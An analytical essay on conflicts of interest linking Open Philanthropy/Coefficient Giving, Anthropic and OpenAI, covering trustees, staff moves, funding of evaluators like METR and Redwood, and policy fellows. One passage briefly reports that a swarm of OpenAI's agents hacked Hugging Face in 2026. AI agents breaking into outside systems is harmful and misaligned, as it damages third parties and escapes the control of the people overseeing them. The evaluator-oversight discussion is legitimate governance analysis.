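Helen Toner is a weaker example of a conflict of interest. She was a former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy when she joined OpenAI's board in September 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. Some people have speculated that he recommended her as his successor. Toner no longer worked for the funder, so she did not hold both roles at once. She also acted against the lab's leadership in November 2023, when she and three other directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. She left the board when he returned.

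### Trustees with ties to Open Philanthropy

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees may not have a financial stake in the company. By October 2026 it had the right to fill four of the seven board seats, one of them vacant, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. One critic pointed out that all five had some connection to Open Philanthropy:

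- Zach Robinson had worked there for three years, more than half of that time as chief of staff.
- Paul Christiano had been a technical adviser since 2012, and his wife, Ajeya Cotra, led AI grantmaking there.
- Neil Buddy Shah had been managing director of GiveWell, which had helped start Open Philanthropy.
- Jason Matheny had started an organisation with over $40 million of Open Philanthropy's money.
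- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a global health charity that had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy.

The critic was surprised that one network took all the powerful roles. The ties were less alike than the list suggests. Only Robinson had been on Open Philanthropy's staff, and Shah's and Bahl's links were mainly through global health. None of these ties gave a trustee a reason to want a higher share price.

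These ties could still have made a trustee less willing to confront Anthropic. Bahl's charity depended heavily on a funder whose co-founder was married to Anthropic's president. She may never have thought about this, but a company that wanted its overseers to look independent could have found at least a few people outside this circle.

Most of these trustees have since left. Matheny resigned in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with policy work at RAND, the think tank he runs, a reason much like Muehlhauser's. Christiano left in April 2024 for the government's AI Safety Institute, and Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. By July, when Anthropic announced former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke's appointment, only Shah remained of the original five. The newest trustee is the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds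 Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

Trustees can't hold a financial stake in Anthropic, but they can apparently go straight from overseeing the company to working for it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had not worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the Trust in January 2026 and stepped down later that year to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

### Recent moves in both directions

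Christiano has now held oversight roles at both companies. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and the committee that oversees safety across the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He estimated a 15% risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the next three years, and did not think the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

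He also kept a post as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models. The OpenAI Foundation said that he would recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusal from all evaluations is unusually strict, and sensible, because a bad result for a competitor's model could benefit OpenAI. Coefficient Giving could apply the same rule by removing grant investigators from all model-testing grants while they are negotiating with a lab. Neither Christiano nor the Foundation mentioned whether he still has any equity from his time at OpenAI, where he led alignment research until 2021.

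The OpenAI Foundation also hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving, where he had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants, to run its work on curing diseases. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger said the Foundation had "hired away" his colleague. Trefethen's old grants had little to do with AI labs, so his move raises few concerns about past decisions.

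The OpenAI Foundation could be a harder case for future hires. It was recruiting for more than 20 roles in 2026 and describes itself as independent of OpenAI, but it owns a large stake in the company. A grantmaker who would never work for an AI company might still apply to the Foundation, and might not think to disclose it as a possible job at a lab.

Moves from the labs to Coefficient Giving are harder to find. One recent recruit, Caleb Watney, came from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Coefficient Giving had funded since its early days. Pay is an obvious reason for the imbalance. Berger has said that Coefficient Giving won't match AI companies' total compensation, though he is considering changes to make its salaries more competitive.

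Several of Carlsmith's former colleagues went to nonprofits instead. Tom Davidson joined the research organisation Forethought in early 2025. That summer, Lukas Finnveden left for Redwood Research, an AI safety group that Coefficient Giving funds. Cotra also left in 2025. Berger mentions METR in his letter as a good home for this kind of research, which suggests, but does not confirm, that she went there.

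A nonprofit job normally comes without lab equity, so it avoids the largest financial conflict. It can create a different conflict, because the nonprofit may apply for funding from the employee's former employer. Marriage can also link a nonprofit researcher to a lab. If Cotra did join METR, she works for an outside evaluator while her husband helps oversee safety at OpenAI.

The table lists the main confirmed moves to labs and the bodies that oversee them. It doesn't count everyone who left Open Philanthropy, so it can't show what proportion of staff go to labs.

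| Person and date | Old role | New role | Power over grants | Known financial interest | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner, 2021 | Former senior research analyst | OpenAI director | None when she joined the board | None known | Had already left Open Philanthropy |
| Zach Robinson, 2023 | Former chief of staff | Anthropic trustee until January 2026 | None known as a trustee | None in Anthropic | Trust's ban on financial stakes |
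| Paul Christiano, 2023 | Technical adviser | Anthropic trustee until April 2024 | Advice only | None in Anthropic | Trust's ban on financial stakes |
| Luke Muehlhauser, until May 2024 | Head of AI governance grants, a job he kept | Anthropic director | Direct | Unknown | Resigned from the board |
| Holden Karnofsky, January 2025 | Former chief executive | Anthropic technical staff | Oversaw AI grants until 2023 | Wife's Anthropic shares | Left Open Philanthropy's staff nine months earlier |
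| Joe Carlsmith, November 2025 | Senior advisor | Anthropic, working on Claude's constitution | None known | Planned to accept equity | Agreement on public writing |
| Jacob Trefethen, 2026 | Head of science and health grants | OpenAI Foundation, head of life sciences | Direct, but not over AI safety | Unknown | None known |
| Paul Christiano, September 2026 | Former technical adviser | OpenAI Foundation director | None known | Unknown | Recusal in his government post |

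## Grants to groups that evaluate or help regulate the labs

A funder's ties to a lab matter most when the funder supports groups that test the lab's models or advise governments on regulating it. Kevin Bass and other critics argue that these groups can't be independent of Anthropic because their money comes from a foundation that owns part of the company. Only one of the evaluators METR and Redwood Research is known to depend on Coefficient Giving, which makes them useful to compare.

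### METR's funding and access

METR relies mainly on donations. Its first large institutional funding came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes plans to test whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents, alongside work at RAND on misuse. Its other listed funders include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and Packard, the AI Security Institute, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. METR does not list Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. However, the list is incomplete and pooled funds can combine money from many donors, so some Good Ventures money may have reached METR indirectly.

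METR has tightened its rules on money from the labs. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. By March 2026 METR was refusing money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* METR said it had also turned down other donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality". It now refuses donations from all employees of frontier labs. However, the labs give METR free access to their models, and its work would be much harder if a lab withdrew that access.

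The terms of access have also changed. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to publish its findings. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to call this work an audit. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

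That spring METR also reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% had to give the same answer as one who put it at zero. Five employees first chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question.

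METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of its own tests and because no one had reported the model automating a field of research. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review but let METR publish it without redactions. The review shows that METR will publicly criticise Anthropic's reasoning, but it is weaker evidence of how METR would act if its conclusion could delay a model, since the two organisations agreed on the level of risk.

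In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports, which removes the main weakness of the spring arrangement. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. The six may find it harder to keep their distance from colleagues they see every day, regardless of who funds METR.

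### Redwood Research

Redwood Research depends far more on Coefficient Giving, which helped it get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside organisations to analyse the breach, as Smith reported in September. Berger told Smith that this kind of safety infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He thought philanthropy could pay for it until governments were ready to regulate, and that some of the people it trained might later work for the regulators.

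It is unclear whether OpenAI paid Redwood for the investigation. A harsh verdict on OpenAI would not show that Redwood was independent of Anthropic, because the two companies compete. If Good Ventures' shares influenced Redwood, they would make it gentler with Anthropic and perhaps tougher on OpenAI.

Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, is in a similar position. Its *Support us* page lists Coefficient Giving grants of $22.7 million in October 2026 and $8.5 million in April 2025. Unlike METR, Epoch also accepts money from large AI labs.

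### From Anthropic's shares to the evaluators

In September 2026 Bass called for a congressional investigation into what he called the "Anthropic Network". He argued that Anthropic's shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio and that Good Ventures pays for most of the network. He concluded that METR can't risk harming the company and is "on Anthropic's payroll". He also included the Tarbell Center, which supports AI journalism, in the network, and argued that the same money pays for both the warnings about AI and the proposed solution.

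Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He told Politico that he had invested to promote safety and would put any returns into his philanthropy.

The current owner of the shares is less certain. Moskovitz and Tuna moved them to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling them. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, according to a *New York Times* article excerpted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). Good Ventures is the obvious candidate. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) says that the stake, then worth roughly $500 million, went to Moskovitz's "charity". But the tax data in ProPublica's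 *Good Ventures Foundation* end in June 2024, before the transfer, so they can't confirm that Good Ventures received the shares.

Bass's figure of $7.7 billion is plausible but unconfirmed. The *Times* reported only that the stake was worth "billions of dollars". KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. If the nonprofit kept the stake, the stake has probably grown a great deal in value this year. Good Ventures had assets of $7.9 billion in June 2024. If Good Ventures received the stake and its other assets have not changed much, Bass's figure would make Anthropic about half of its portfolio.

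Good Ventures could keep making grants without the shares. Its 2024 assets of $7.9 billion would cover about 20 years of spending at that year's rate of $377 million, and it also received $801 million in contributions in 2024. But Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, and at that pace the same assets would last only about four years if no other donor contributed. Bass is therefore right that a fall in Anthropic's share price could shrink future grants, though he exaggerates when he predicts that METR's funders would fail along with the company.

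His argument does not hold for METR, which has no known grant from Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving and takes no money from Anthropic. It fits Redwood and Epoch much better, but even Redwood's Coefficient grant does not mean Anthropic pays Redwood. When a foundation sells shares, the money comes from other investors, and Anthropic can't stop a grant because it dislikes a report.

The remaining incentive is that a damaging report could reduce the foundation's wealth, but this is probably weak for any one evaluator, which would bear only a small part of the loss. An evaluator has more reason to worry about annoying the Coefficient Giving staff who decide on its next grant. If those staff have friends at Anthropic or hope to work there, the evaluator may be cautious even if the foundation has sold every share. Bass makes a similar point when he complains that the same people "shuffle between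 organizations", but he treats it as part of the financial argument. The argument about personal ties also applies to METR better than the financial one does, because METR worked with Karnofsky on the idea of an RSP while his wife was Anthropic's president.

Stan (2026) makes the financial argument more carefully in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. She thinks independent scrutiny of the labs is coming to depend on what the labs are worth. That fairly describes where the money may come from next, especially if Anthropic's employees give away much of their new wealth. Smith expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main vehicles for AI companies' new philanthropic money, and Coefficient Giving's website invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. A funder that hopes to raise money from Anthropic's staff has a reason to stay on good terms with them,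 even if Good Ventures sells its existing shares.

### Fellows in Congress and the White House

Coefficient Giving's grants also pay for people who advise governments. Politico found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for three senators leading the work on AI legislation. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI.

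Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws or brief lawmakers on matters where their backers might gain. He argued that the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress, and "that is a conflict of interest". David Skaggs, a former chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics board, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

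Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the organisation had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He called the idea that its staff, funders or grantees were motivated by money "misguided". He also said Muehlhauser, then on Anthropic's board, had no financial interest in the company.

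A 2022 Open Philanthropy document casts some doubt on the denial about screening. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but also that they did not need any particular worldview. Levine would not disclose how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows beyond an initial grant of about $3 million, and Zwetsloot did not answer a question about its share of Horizon's budget. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which draws on the foundation's tax filings, later showed $11.84 million in general support for Horizon in a single year.

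Stretton's first rule would apply even if Moskovitz had never invested in Anthropic, because Open Philanthropy had strong views on AI policy. It would also rule out many useful fellowships, since a foundation with no interest in AI policy is unlikely to pay for AI fellows. Skaggs's proposal is easier to defend, because a senator can weigh a fellow's advice better knowing who pays the fellow and which lab, if any, the fellow used to work for.

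His rule on financial gain depends on whether the proposed laws would help the labs. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought licensing would entrench a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine replied that the proposed rules would burden the largest labs and spare smaller competitors. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners", while OpenAI's Sam Altman supported it. A fellow who promoted licensing would therefore have opposed Anthropic's stated position.

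Three years later, the Washington Examiner described a similar network in the Biden White House. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), worked there from March 2021 to June 2022. Documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that he brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help write AI policy. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. Buchanan later helped design limits on advanced chip exports to China. In 2025, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep those limits.

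Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that appointments like Buchanan's let AI companies shape policy from inside the government. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Georgetown paid his salary, but the government reimbursed the university each month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his work at the White House. The newspaper also points out that donors often support people who already agree with them.

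This is weak evidence that the shares had any influence. Anthropic was a new company when Matheny and Buchanan joined the government, and its support for the export limits in 2025 does not show that it helped write them. The personal connections are easier to see. Matheny went from a think tank that depended on Open Philanthropy to the White House and then to RAND. As RAND's chief executive, he received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy in spring 2023 to spend at his discretion, and that September he became an Anthropic trustee. Anyone choosing experts from such a small field could have made some of these appointments in good faith, but the people involved would still have found it awkward to oppose one another.

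### What biased grantmaking would look like

If Coefficient Giving favours the labs, groups that want to pause AI development or regulate it strictly should find it harder to get grants than groups whose work the labs find useful, such as technical research and model testing. The Anthropic shares give Good Ventures a reason to protect that company in particular, and the reason has grown stronger as the shares have risen in value. The prospect of a job, however, could lead grantmakers to favour any lab that might hire them.

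Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", Transformer reports. A biased funder would refuse, but an unbiased one might also refuse if it thought campaigning for a pause was ineffective or harmful. Transformer also says that groups such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute will probably receive little of the money that Anthropic's employees give away. That would be the employees' own choice, though it would matter more if Coefficient Giving advised them.

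Some of Coefficient Giving's grants are evidence against a bias towards Anthropic. It is the main funder of Transformer, which published Elmore's accusation and criticism of donations from Anthropic's staff. In 2023, several experts at think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy supported licensing, including Matheny and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security. Jeff Alstott of RAND shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff. RAND said the funding had no bearing on its recommendations. Even so, Open Philanthropy was clearly willing to fund organisations whose experts wanted stricter rules than Anthropic did, and Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board evidently did not prevent it from doing so.

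These examples count against a simple bias towards Anthropic, but licensing threatens a lab much less than a pause would. A funder could support moderate regulation and still avoid the few groups that want to stop the labs. Moskovitz has said that Anthropic and the other frontier labs "should slow down and stop racing", but a large grant to a group campaigning for that would be more convincing than his statement.

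Anthropic has also split acrimoniously from the safety movement that helped create it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. That split is hard to reconcile with Bass's picture of a network that has too much at stake to harm Anthropic, though the people who fell out with the company may not be those who depend on Coefficient Giving.

Berger has said little in public about this kind of bias. When Smith mentioned the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger replied that it definitely was not. He did not think Coefficient Giving had the same "personal stakes" as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He also said that people don't necessarily want AI companies to regulate themselves. He did not discuss Good Ventures' shares, staff who had moved to Anthropic or grants to the labs' critics. But Coefficient Giving has publicly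 asked other funders to "correct our blind spots".

Coefficient Giving could test whether job prospects affect investigators' decisions by comparing the proposals that investigators turned down before leaving for labs with those that their colleagues turned down. The investigators all recommend grants from much the same pool of money, so the shares could not easily explain a difference. But the comparison would need more cases than are publicly known.
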